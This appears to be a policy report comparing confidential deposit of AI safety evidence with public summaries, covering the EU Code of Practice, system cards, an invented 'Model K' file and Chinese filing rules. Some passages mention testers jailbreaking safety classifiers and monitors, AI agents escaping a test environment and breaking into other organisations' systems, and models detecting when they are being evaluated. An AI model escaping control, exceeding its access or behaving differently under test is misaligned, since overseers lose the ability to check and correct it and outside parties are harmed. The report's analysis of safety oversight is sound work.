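# Publishing a Summary and Depositing the Full Safety File: Confidential Disclosure of Evidence on High-Risk AI Models

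## What is published, what is deposited, and with whom

In confidential disclosure of AI safety evidence, the developer of a powerful AI model publishes a summary of its safety testing and gives the complete record to a government authority or another recognised body, which keeps it secret. Before releasing a new model, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The results concern people far outside the company, who would have to rely on the developer's assurances if it published nothing. But the records also contain test questions about pathogens, notes on how testers got past the safeguards, and training details valuable to competitors, so publishing everything may help attackers or rivals.

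In this report, the full file is the complete, unredacted technical evidence on a model's risks and safeguards. The public summary is a shortened or redacted version of the file that anyone can read. Redacting a document means removing particular passages before others see it. Depositing the file means giving it to a holder, which is an authority or recognised body that keeps it confidential.

### Which models

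"High-risk model" here means a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, that could contribute to catastrophic harm, for instance through a mass-casualty weapon, an attack on critical infrastructure or an escape from human control. The EU's AI Act uses the similar term "high-risk systems" for AI products classed by their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and these can contain quite weak models. The Act has a separate category for the most powerful general models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs there once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

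That number is a rough proxy. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that five to 15 companies would fall under them, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) adds a test based on content, so its proposal also covers any paper that reports an evaluation of dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or autonomous hacking, however little computing the model took. This report uses "high-risk" in a sense closer to that second test.

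### What the full file contains

The most useful official list of contents is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out what signatories must include in the Model Report they give the EU's AI Office.

The file begins with risk scenarios, which trace how the model could cause a given harm and estimate the risk. The developer then describes its tests, including the tasks, the scoring, the results, and how the model compares with humans on the same tasks. It also describes its elicitation, the work of drawing out everything the model can do. Testers may remove the model's trained refusals, give it software tools, or let it reason for longer. A model that does badly on one plain prompt can do far better after such work, so a low score means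 little until the reader knows how hard the testers tried.

Under the chapter, the file should include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant test, along with any transcript that materially shaped the developer's understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for more. The samples are chosen at random because a developer could otherwise pick the reassuring ones.

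The developer also lists its safeguards and their limitations, and compares the risk when the safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. It explains how it protects the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any safeguards. To explain its decision to release the model, it states why it finds the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin it left, which foreseeable changes would overturn that reasoning, and whether external evaluators (testers or reviewers from outside the company) influenced the decision. Under the chapter, the developer also gives a high-level account of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, which may be the information competitors would most want to see.

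### What a system card shows

The public mostly sees safety evidence through the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from four companies and found that developers commonly compress internal evidence into scorecards, labels and threshold statements, while keeping much of the decisive evidence inside the company. The documents were uneven, though. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model gave the risk both before and after safeguards, so readers could separate what the model can do from what the finished product allows.

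*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a finer-grained check for chemical and biological tests, listing 28 things that a reader needs to judge one. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied this checklist to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. They scored 23 criteria. At least one card met 16 of them in whole or in part, and no card met the other seven. No card gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would admit that its conclusion was wrong.

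One of their cases shows how much a detail of method can matter. On a virology test, o3 scored 59%, the same as OpenAI's earlier model o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and named that format in the card without explaining how it might affect the result. When SecureBio, the test's designer, ran the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may explain why the two models had appeared equal.

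Those cards date from spring 2025. A year later, Vishwarupe and colleagues still found that developers who report a red-team exercise (a deliberate attempt to make the model do harm) almost never publish its protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold. They treat Claude Mythos Preview as the most cooperative case of disclosure at the time, with a public technical report and independent evaluations, but key sections of even its risk report remained redacted.

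Developers publish their doubts briefly. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Both statements are candid, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the doubt comes from a borderline score, a weak test or a disagreement among reviewers.

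### Model K: one result, written twice

The example below illustrates the gap. Model K, its developer and all the figures are invented, and the layout is adapted from the sample passages that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for their checklist.

Model K's developer worries that a small group with some training in biology might try to grow a known pathogen and get stuck when laboratory steps fail. It therefore tests whether the model can work out what went wrong in a failed experiment. The invented public summary reads:

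> Model K scored 44% on our test of laboratory troubleshooting, below the 50% level that would concern us. We judge, with some uncertainty, that it does not give serious help with biological weapons.

The corresponding page of the full file, equally invented, looks like this:

| Entry | Model K's full file (invented) |
|---|---|
| Risk scenario | Four biology graduates with a small budget try to grow a known pathogen; failed laboratory steps are their main obstacle |
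| Test | 120 questions, each with several correct answers to find; one sample question, naming the pathogen and the method |
| Threshold, fixed two months before testing | Below 50%: strong evidence that the ability is absent. 50% or more: further testing needed |
| Human scores | Biology graduates 34%; specialist virologists 58% |
| Model as sold | 22%, because it refused most questions |
| Refusals removed, plain prompt | 44% (95% confidence interval 35–53%) |
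| Refusals removed, search tools and longer reasoning | 53% (95% confidence interval 44–62%); run finished four days before release |
| Transcripts | Five random samples; in two, the model correctly repairs a failed procedure |
| Safeguards | A filter stopped 97 of 100 attempts to get round it; exact wording of the three that succeeded |
| Weight security | Who can copy the weights, and through which systems |
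| Reasons for release | Three of five reviewers found the risk acceptable with the filter in place; two wanted more tests first |

The published score is accurate, but it is the lower of the two scores the developer got with refusals removed, and the higher one crosses the developer's own threshold. The developer can easily defend omitting the sample question, the repaired procedures and the three successful wordings, which could help an attacker, and the entry on weight security, which could help a thief. The 53% figure and the split among the reviewers would teach an attacker very little, and the developer most likely left them out because they are awkward. Someone who has only the summary cannot tell whether anything was left out, or whether the reason was security or embarrassment.

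McCaslin and colleagues propose a partial remedy that amounts to a small deposit. A developer may leave hazardous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a national AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement about them.

### Escrow and ordinary filing

People often call such a deposit "escrow", a word with a narrower meaning in commerce. There, a third party holds money or property and passes it on when conditions the main parties agreed in advance are met. Software companies adapted escrow to source code, the human-readable text of a program. A firm that licenses a payroll program, for example, depends on the supplier to maintain it. Anyone else who took over that work would need the source code, which suppliers guard as a trade secret. So the supplier deposits a copy with an escrow agent, who releases it to the customer only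 if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program as the contract promised.

The agreed event is a release condition, and it gives the customer a claim on the deposit that the supplier cannot later withdraw. An ordinary confidential filing has no release condition. A company sends documents to a regulator, officials read them, and the law protects any confidential business information in them (commercial or technical information that the regulator may not publish). Outsiders might still obtain parts of the filing through a court or a freedom-of-information request, but no one promised them in advance that a particular event would open it. A regulator also has to read its filings to do its job, whereas an escrow agent doesn't need to understand the code it holds.

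Most AI arrangements so far are filings in this sense. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report subject to the Act's confidentiality rules, and no date or event opens it to other readers. The term "escrow" is therefore best kept for deposits with release conditions.

### Four arrangements

There are three main alternatives to depositing the file and publishing a summary. In all four arrangements the developer produces most of the evidence, but they differ in who reads it and who describes it to everyone else.

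| Arrangement | Who sees the full file | Who sees a summary | Who writes the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit and public summary | The holder | Everyone | The developer |
| Full publication | Everyone | Everyone | The developer, and any reader who wants to write another |
| Record kept by the developer, examined by outsiders | The developer; external evaluators see what it shows them | Everyone, if the parties publish one | The evaluators or the developer |
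| Review by government alone | The developer and officials | Officials; the public only if they choose to publish | The authority, if anyone |

The deposit has supporters beyond the EU. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same division for models that companies use internally, with high-level summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties.

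Where the developer keeps the record, the "external evaluators" in the table have very different degrees of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can put questions to the model and receive minimal information about it. At the highest, they can inspect its internals and retrain it, and they receive comprehensive information, including the developer's own test results. The time allowed also varies, and two outside bodies had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

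Such an examination can be narrow even after something has gone wrong. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved. They wrote the public report, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information from it.

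A developer can treat different parts of the file differently, and a sensible scheme probably would. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose sorting evidence claim by claim for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would publish whatever they can release without material risk. They would show the rest to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary with the reasons for each redaction. If they can't show some evidence to anyone, they may still mention it, but they may not use it to support a claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. Under those rules, Model K's developer would have to publish the 53% and let the panel read the transcripts. If it refused to show the transcripts to anyone, it could not use them to argue that Model K was safe to release.

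## The case for depositing the full file and publishing a summary

Supporters of the deposit point to what an official could do with the full file. The file on Model K, for example, contains the exact wording of the three attempts that beat the filter, so an official could repeat them once the developer reports a repair, and also try them on a competitor's model. The 53% score crosses the developer's own threshold for further testing, so the official could ask why the model went on sale four days later without it. Neither step requires publishing the file, and very few readers other than attackers could do anything useful with the three wordings.

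There is some evidence that confidential detail gets used in this way. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internal deployments, describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found ways round them, including requests disguised in ciphers and "universal jailbreaks", single tricks that get many kinds of forbidden request past the filters. The companies then used the findings to strengthen the filters. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. These cases support confidentiality more than filing, because the testers had working systems and would probably have found less if they had only read a description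 of the filters.

Other parts of the file would be useless to an attacker but very valuable to a rival. One example is the share of its computing power that a company devotes to its own internal models. Outsiders could use this figure to estimate how fast the company is automating AI research, which matters for safety. But Charnock and colleagues point out that competitors who saw a large shift might speed up their own internal work. Publishing the figure could therefore harm the public as well as the company, and disclosing it to an official in confidence avoids that.

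Keeping the full file confidential should make developers more candid about what they put in it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the fears that discourage developers from disclosing. An honest account of an accident can damage a company's reputation and be used against it in court. A legal duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously so that they have less to disclose. These fears should be weaker when a developer expects only officials to read the file, and it then has less reason to let its lawyers and publicists tone down the contents.

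How much confidentiality increases a company's candour depends on who holds the file. A regulator keeps embarrassing results out of the newspapers, but it can also fine the company. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reporting cannot remove the risk that officials will dislike what they find. A holder with no power to punish might therefore get more candid reports. Kolt and colleagues propose legal "safe harbours" that would protect a company from liability for what it reports, along with penalties for deliberately or negligently false reports. The company would then be safer telling the regulator about a bad result than hiding it. However, both papers' arguments rest on incentives, and neither paper includes a comparison of confidential and public reports from the same company, so it remains a plausible guess that confidentiality increases candour.

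The public gets the conclusion and, supporters would say, a better reason to believe it. When only the company holds the evidence, readers have to take its summary on trust. Once an official also has the file, a false summary would contradict a document that the official can read. Readers of Model K's summary would still not see the 53%, but they would know that someone with authority could.

### Three proposals, 2024 to 2026

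The idea began as a way to inform governments, and the public summary came later. In Kolt and colleagues' 2024 framework, officials receive everything, including descriptions of future training runs. Other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society, receive information about risks, accidents and safeguards, but not about how a company builds its models. Developers get this information only if they contribute some of their own. The framework does not include the public among the recipients.

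Kolt and colleagues call the sorting "differential disclosure". A report on an accident, for example, would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods and data. Copies for other developers could also omit the company's name. A company might show evidence of a dangerous capability to some government agencies and not others. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were based, so the paper is a fair guide to what a developer might accept. Kolt and colleagues also say the holder would need tight security, technical skill, legal power to respond, and independence. They warn that governments would have to build up that combination over time.

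*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lighter scheme in which each national government would keep a database of the most capable models. Developers would enter a model before releasing it and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to develop it, and its general design, security and test results. Most of this would be information that developers already had, and they would not need to obtain a licence or meet a safety standard. The paper says the registry's holder should be "pragmatically confidential and secure".

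Under the registry proposal, besides fining developers a percentage of turnover, governments would require any business using a frontier model to check that the model was registered. A developer that skipped the registry would then lose customers even if no official noticed. But a registry entry contains much less than the full file. Officials would learn that Model K exists and that it scored 53%, but they wouldn't have the transcripts they need to interpret the score.

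By 2026 the gap that worried Charnock and colleagues was a different one. Companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house, to write code and do AI research, and such a model may shape its successors without ever having a public launch or a system card. They propose a report every 90 days, in a public and a confidential version, or sooner if the company's use of these models changes significantly. If companies will not answer every question on their list, Charnock and colleagues would put four first:

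- which worrying behaviours the company monitors its models for, and how it plans to respond to them
- how far the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

They also suggest that a company could tell regulators immediately how an internal model is related to its public ones and publish the same information after a short delay, which would make the release condition simply a date.

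Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that someone without access to the models can hardly verify such a report, and that a developer could understate the risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a written record can be held against the company later. They also accept that, until the dangers of disclosure are better understood, companies will decide what goes into the public version and what stays in the private one. The EU's rulebook, the only large scheme of this kind in force for frontier models, gives companies much the same discretion.

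### What the AI Office receives

The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025. The chairs who led the drafting wrote that the AI Office would receive "unique information" about how companies manage risk, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the safety chapter. The chapter's measures set out that information. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 cover what goes into the Model Report. The tests, elicitation, safeguards and six-month plans described earlier come mostly from Measure 7.3.

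Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model's design and training, the versions available, and how people use it, including any use in building or checking other models. The developer also submits its specification for the model's behaviour: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before a user types anything). *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues that this material is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards are appropriate. The Code does not specify how detailed the principles must be, or which system prompt to submit when one model runs with several.

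Under Measure 7.2, Model K's developer would have to give its reasons for releasing the model and describe how it reached that decision, which on a natural reading includes the three-to-two split among the reviewers. Under Measure 7.3, it would have to supply all the test results relevant to the risk and compare scores across test settings, so it could not leave out the 53%. It would also have to name the attackers that its security is meant to stop, which must include a criminal group roughly as capable as ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. If outside evaluators took part, the developer may arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had, rather than describing this itself.

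Measure 7.4 adds any available reports by those evaluators, who keep control over publishing their own findings. A company that used no such evaluators has to justify this on the grounds that either the model is no riskier than an earlier one or the company found nobody qualified after a real search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

The most valuable secrets are those covered by Measure 7.5, which requires the developer to tell the AI Office if its work changes the wider picture of risk. It might have found a pattern that suggests new ways to make models more capable, a design that needs far less computing power, or a way to spread training across many sites. These discoveries could undermine safety rules that assume dangerous models need enormous, visible data centres. Few companies would publish them unprompted, and they may matter more to officials than any single test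 score, so this is where a deposit is most likely to be worth having for its own sake.

Even a long list of contents leaves the developer considerable discretion. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Code names the stages at which a company owes disclosure but lets the company decide what is relevant at each. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra says that when the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. OpenAI presented this as a matter of method, but it is a choice about whether overestimating or underestimating the model's abilities is the worse mistake.

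The choice of how to score refusals can decide the result. Model K as sold scored 22% because it refused most questions. Under OpenAI's rule, those refusals would count as successes, and the same run would score above 72%. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers must make such judgements, and that every developer state its choice at each one. Officials could then compare companies and challenge the outliers. This seems an easy improvement, since developers would have to disclose their choices but could keep them.

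### When the file arrives, and what stays behind

The measures set different terms for each document:

| Document | Who can read it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety framework (Measure 1.4) | The AI Office, unredacted | Within five business days of the company approving it or an update |
| Model Report (7.7) | The AI Office, unredacted except where national security law requires cuts | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later on conditions |
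| Updated Model Report (7.6 and 7.7) | The AI Office, on the same terms | Within five business days of approval; at least every six months for the company's most capable models |
| Detailed technical records (10.1) | The AI Office, on request | The company keeps them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Summaries of the framework and Model Report (10.2) | Everyone | No deadline |

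The measures contain no approval step, so a developer may release its model when it delivers the report, before any official has opened it. Only companies that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may use the 15-day delay, and they must send an interim report in the meantime. The interim report must give the reasons for release and any changes to the wider picture of risk, but it need not include the test results. People may therefore be using a model for up to three weeks while the AI Office, like the public in most cases, has the developer's conclusion but not the evidence for it.

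A report also goes out of date. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must revise it when there are reasonable grounds to think the case for release has been seriously weakened, for instance by an accident, new tools that make the model more capable, or better tests that show the old ones were wrong. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the revision before releasing the change.

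The six-month rule for top models is a backstop with exceptions. A company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for every risk identified. The first two exceptions are easy to defend, but a company that releases models quickly could use the second often, replacing its report on a widely used model with a report on a different one.

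The exception for national security is short but may be important. Most of the leading developers that have signed are American, and some tests of whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons could draw on classified material. If American law forbade a company to share those results, the company could lawfully remove them from the copy it sends to Brussels. The deposit would then lack the most hazardous material in the file, which it was meant to let someone in authority read. There is no public evidence of whether any company has removed such results.

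The AI Office gets some of the evidence only if it asks. Under Measure 10.1, the company keeps a detailed account of the model's architecture, its tests and their results, and its safeguards. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, though it need not gather them in one place until the AI Office requests them. The Office also gets most transcripts only on request. An official who sees five random samples from Model K's 120 questions can get a sense of the test but can do very little to check the score.

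So the EU scheme is a mixture. The AI Office receives the developer's long report on its evidence, with samples attached, and the developer keeps most of the evidence. Even the report may stay on the developer's computers, because Measure 7.7 requires "access", which a company can provide through a link. An official who wants to show in five years' time what a company knew on the day of release should save a copy.

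### How much the public is owed

Under Measure 10.2, companies will publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level.

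The duty to publish a summary depends on whether publication is "necessary", and the measure does not assign that decision to anyone, so in practice the developer decides first. On a generous reading, publication is nearly always necessary because outside scientists often catch mistakes, which helps to assess a risk. According to the chapter's introduction, every measure should be interpreted in light of that aim. But a company could equally argue that the AI Office already has the complete report and can assess the risk itself, so the public doesn't need a summary. On that reading, a better deposit weakens the duty to publish. Supporters present the deposit and the summary as a package, but the wording lets a company use the deposit as an excuse for not publishing.

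The developer also writes the summary. Measure 10.2 does not require the developer to mark or explain its cuts, though Vishwarupe and colleagues' scheme for research papers would, and it does not require the AI Office to compare the summary with the report. Model K's two published sentences give a result and a judgement. With a third sentence saying that a filter blocks dangerous requests, they would arguably meet the required minimum, even if the 53% figure and the reviewers' doubts appeared only in the Model Report.

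The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models relies on comparison with a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has been through the full risk assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or one that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. In both cases the company must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model from before July 2025 can therefore be the reference model even if it never had a Model Report.

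The new model then has to pass three checks:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

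The purpose is sensible, because a company that sells a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed shouldn't have to start again. A new flagship that beats its predecessor on the benchmarks will normally fail the second check. But this approach relies heavily on quick benchmarks, and an easy format can hide a real difference between models, as it may have done with o3 and o1 on the virology test. That pair would have failed on general ability anyway, but a model trained to be good at biology and average at everything else might pass.

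The Code defines "similarly safe" separately for each risk, so a model can qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. A company can skip the six-month update only if its model qualifies for every identified risk. The sentence on public summaries has no such condition. The drafters presumably meant it to apply there too, but a company that wanted to publish less could point to the difference.

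The exemption also removes the requirements for a public summary, an independent outside evaluation and regular updates. The company must still justify its claim to the exemption in the Model Report, so officials can contest it, but outsiders can't. If the company publishes nothing, they may not even learn that it has made the claim.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in the month the Code came out that these conditions significantly reduce public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. It still rated the chapter as much more rigorous than what companies were doing at the time. Both judgements look right, because the Code requires a lot of companies in private but rather little in public.

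### Who has signed, and what has appeared

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it makes dealing with the regulator easier. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. Providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page that the European Commission updates, listed 21 companies in September 2026, including those four, Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which had said before the Code took effect that it would not sign, was not listed. No Chinese developer was listed either, so the companies behind the strongest freely downloadable models are outside the arrangement.

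The main public summaries are still the developers' own system cards and risk reports, some of which go well past the minimum in Measure 10.2. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI admitted in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying good behaviour. Measure 7.5 of the Code gives this sort of change as an example of what belongs in the confidential report, yet OpenAI published it. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company also explained publicly in July 2026 how its safety work fits the Code.

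None of this is good evidence that Measure 10.2 works. Developers were publishing system cards before the Code existed, and Meta, which has not signed, was clearer about risk in its Muse Spark report than some signatories were in theirs. Rivalry and reputation may explain what developers publish at least as well as the Code does. A company that published much less than it does now might still comply.

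Much less is known about the Model Reports. The Commission's page on the Code names the companies that have signed but lists no reports or models, so a reader cannot tell how many reports the AI Office holds or which models they cover. Some reports may not be due yet because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Much of the early contact between companies and officials was informal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's main tool since 2025, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

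The best outside evidence about the deposited material is unfavourable. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The account does not specify whether those documents included Model Reports.

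### China's filings

Chinese developers make their deposits at home, under rules older than the EU's. China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise large numbers of people. Within ten working days of launch, the company files with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, or one of its provincial offices. The company gives its name, the type of algorithm and the field of use, and attaches its own assessment of the algorithm's safety and a proposed text for publication. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry without the assessment, which it keeps. The company must display the number in its app or on its website.

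Interim measures on generative AI extended this to chatbots and similar services in August 2023 and added a security assessment. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for this assessment. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords for blocking unwanted material. The public sees little beyond the regulator's lists, which give the name of the service, the company, the province and the date of approval, and which covered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

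This shows that a government can run a deposit for hundreds of services, but this deposit has a rather different purpose. The 2024 document concentrates on forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights, so a company could pass without showing whether its model helps to make a weapon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report to which Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent contributed, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Unlike the EU's Model Report, the filing also serves in practice as permission to launch a generative service.

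Unlike the EU's arrangement, the Chinese lists publicly record each completed filing, so anyone can look up whether a given chatbot has been through the process. European readers have far more detailed documents about GPT-6 Astra than Chinese readers have about most of the services on those lists, but they cannot find out from the Commission's page whether OpenAI has filed a Model Report on it. A public list of each model's name, its company and the date of its latest report would reveal nothing that an attacker or competitor could use.

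## The case for publishing everything

Supporters of full publication want outsiders to be able to read the evidence, not just see from a list of filings that it exists. The most ambitious proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would regulate the strongest models together and give up most of their research secrets. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes the group's favoured regime, in which outsiders could see almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs.

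Even under this regime, the weights and customers' data would stay confidential. But anyone could read most of Model K's file, rerun its tests and design new ones.

### What a small office could miss

The best argument for this much openness comes from a METR staff member who has tried to work with less. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes how METR prepared its Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI companies lose control of their own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to justify in advance how each item it wanted to publish bore on that danger, so it could ask only about problems it had already thought of, and couldn't make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner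 about any doors that might be unlocked.

For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss the companies' answers. Once the redactions were finished, other researchers joined the discussion and raised many considerations that the small group had missed. This is first-hand testimony that more readers help, although the essay doesn't identify a particular error they caught. An AI Office official could ask broader questions than METR, but would face the same restriction on discussing the answers with outside scientists.

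The METR author thinks that researchers at competing companies would be especially good checkers, because they have the most relevant expertise and a strong incentive to complain. A confidential deposit excludes them more firmly than any other readers. The author concedes that total transparency would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China, and expects to have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits.

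Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) add in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that thousands of people outside the companies are willing to test models for risks, far more than the companies employ or hire to do so. But many of them need permission as well as information, because companies' terms of service often forbid such research. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection to do it.

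Publication would also stop officials from keeping bad news to themselves. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about California's first attempt at an AI safety law. But in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), they share a fear that only the companies and a few top officials will know about systems of world-changing ability, which they consider incompatible with republican government. They give no example of officials suppressing an AI finding, so this is a worry about what secrecy would allow.

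Their own proposal is milder than Plan A. Companies would publish their safety cases, the arguments for why their models won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive passages removed. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends publishing a report of the evidence for and against danger instead, because researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. It also allows redactions. Very few people want literally everything published, and most of the disagreement is about how much a company may remove.

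### Defences that can survive publication

Computer security offers a general reason to remove very little from a safety file before publishing it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captured a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret users can change, should need protecting. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a whole encryption system may take years. Publishing the design also lets friendly experts look for weaknesses before the enemy does.

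Kerckhoffs's principle fits the protection of a model's weights quite well. Model K's developer could reveal that it encrypts the weights and that two people must approve every copy, while keeping the passwords and the approvers' names secret. If a thief could get in just by learning the procedure, the procedure is too weak. The principle also applies to the rules for stopping a release, which should work even if everyone knows them.

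It fits the filter on Model K less well, because this kind of filter is a trained model with no key, and its mistakes are spread through its weights. An attacker with a copy could try millions of wordings in private until one got through. The developer may then need to retrain the filter, and a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. Bommasani and colleagues warn that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI, but they still want people who find a specific flaw to tell those who can repair it before telling everyone else. Model K's developer could follow that approach by describing the filter in general terms now and publishing the three successful wordings after fixing it.

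Kerckhoffs's principle applies to defences, but the file also contains other material, such as test questions. A question that names a pathogen and a method is hazardous however good the safeguards are. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, since they may end up in a later model's training data. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, studied 19 tests of models' behaviour and 36 of their abilities, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that a setting looks fake. They don't attribute this to publication, but detailed public descriptions of such tests could plausibly make the problem worse.

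### Twelve frameworks compared

The most thorough outside reviews so far have examined companies' promises. Twelve developers have published frontier AI frameworks, which are their standing policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

The team adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. The scale had seven steps, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary account. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for every score, with quotations, so a company can see where it lost marks and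 dispute the score.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues then combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these best practices would score 54%, three times the median. This supports the claim that publication lets companies copy good safeguards from their rivals, since a company could improve a great deal by doing so. But the frameworks were already public when the researchers scored them, and most companies evidently had not copied much.

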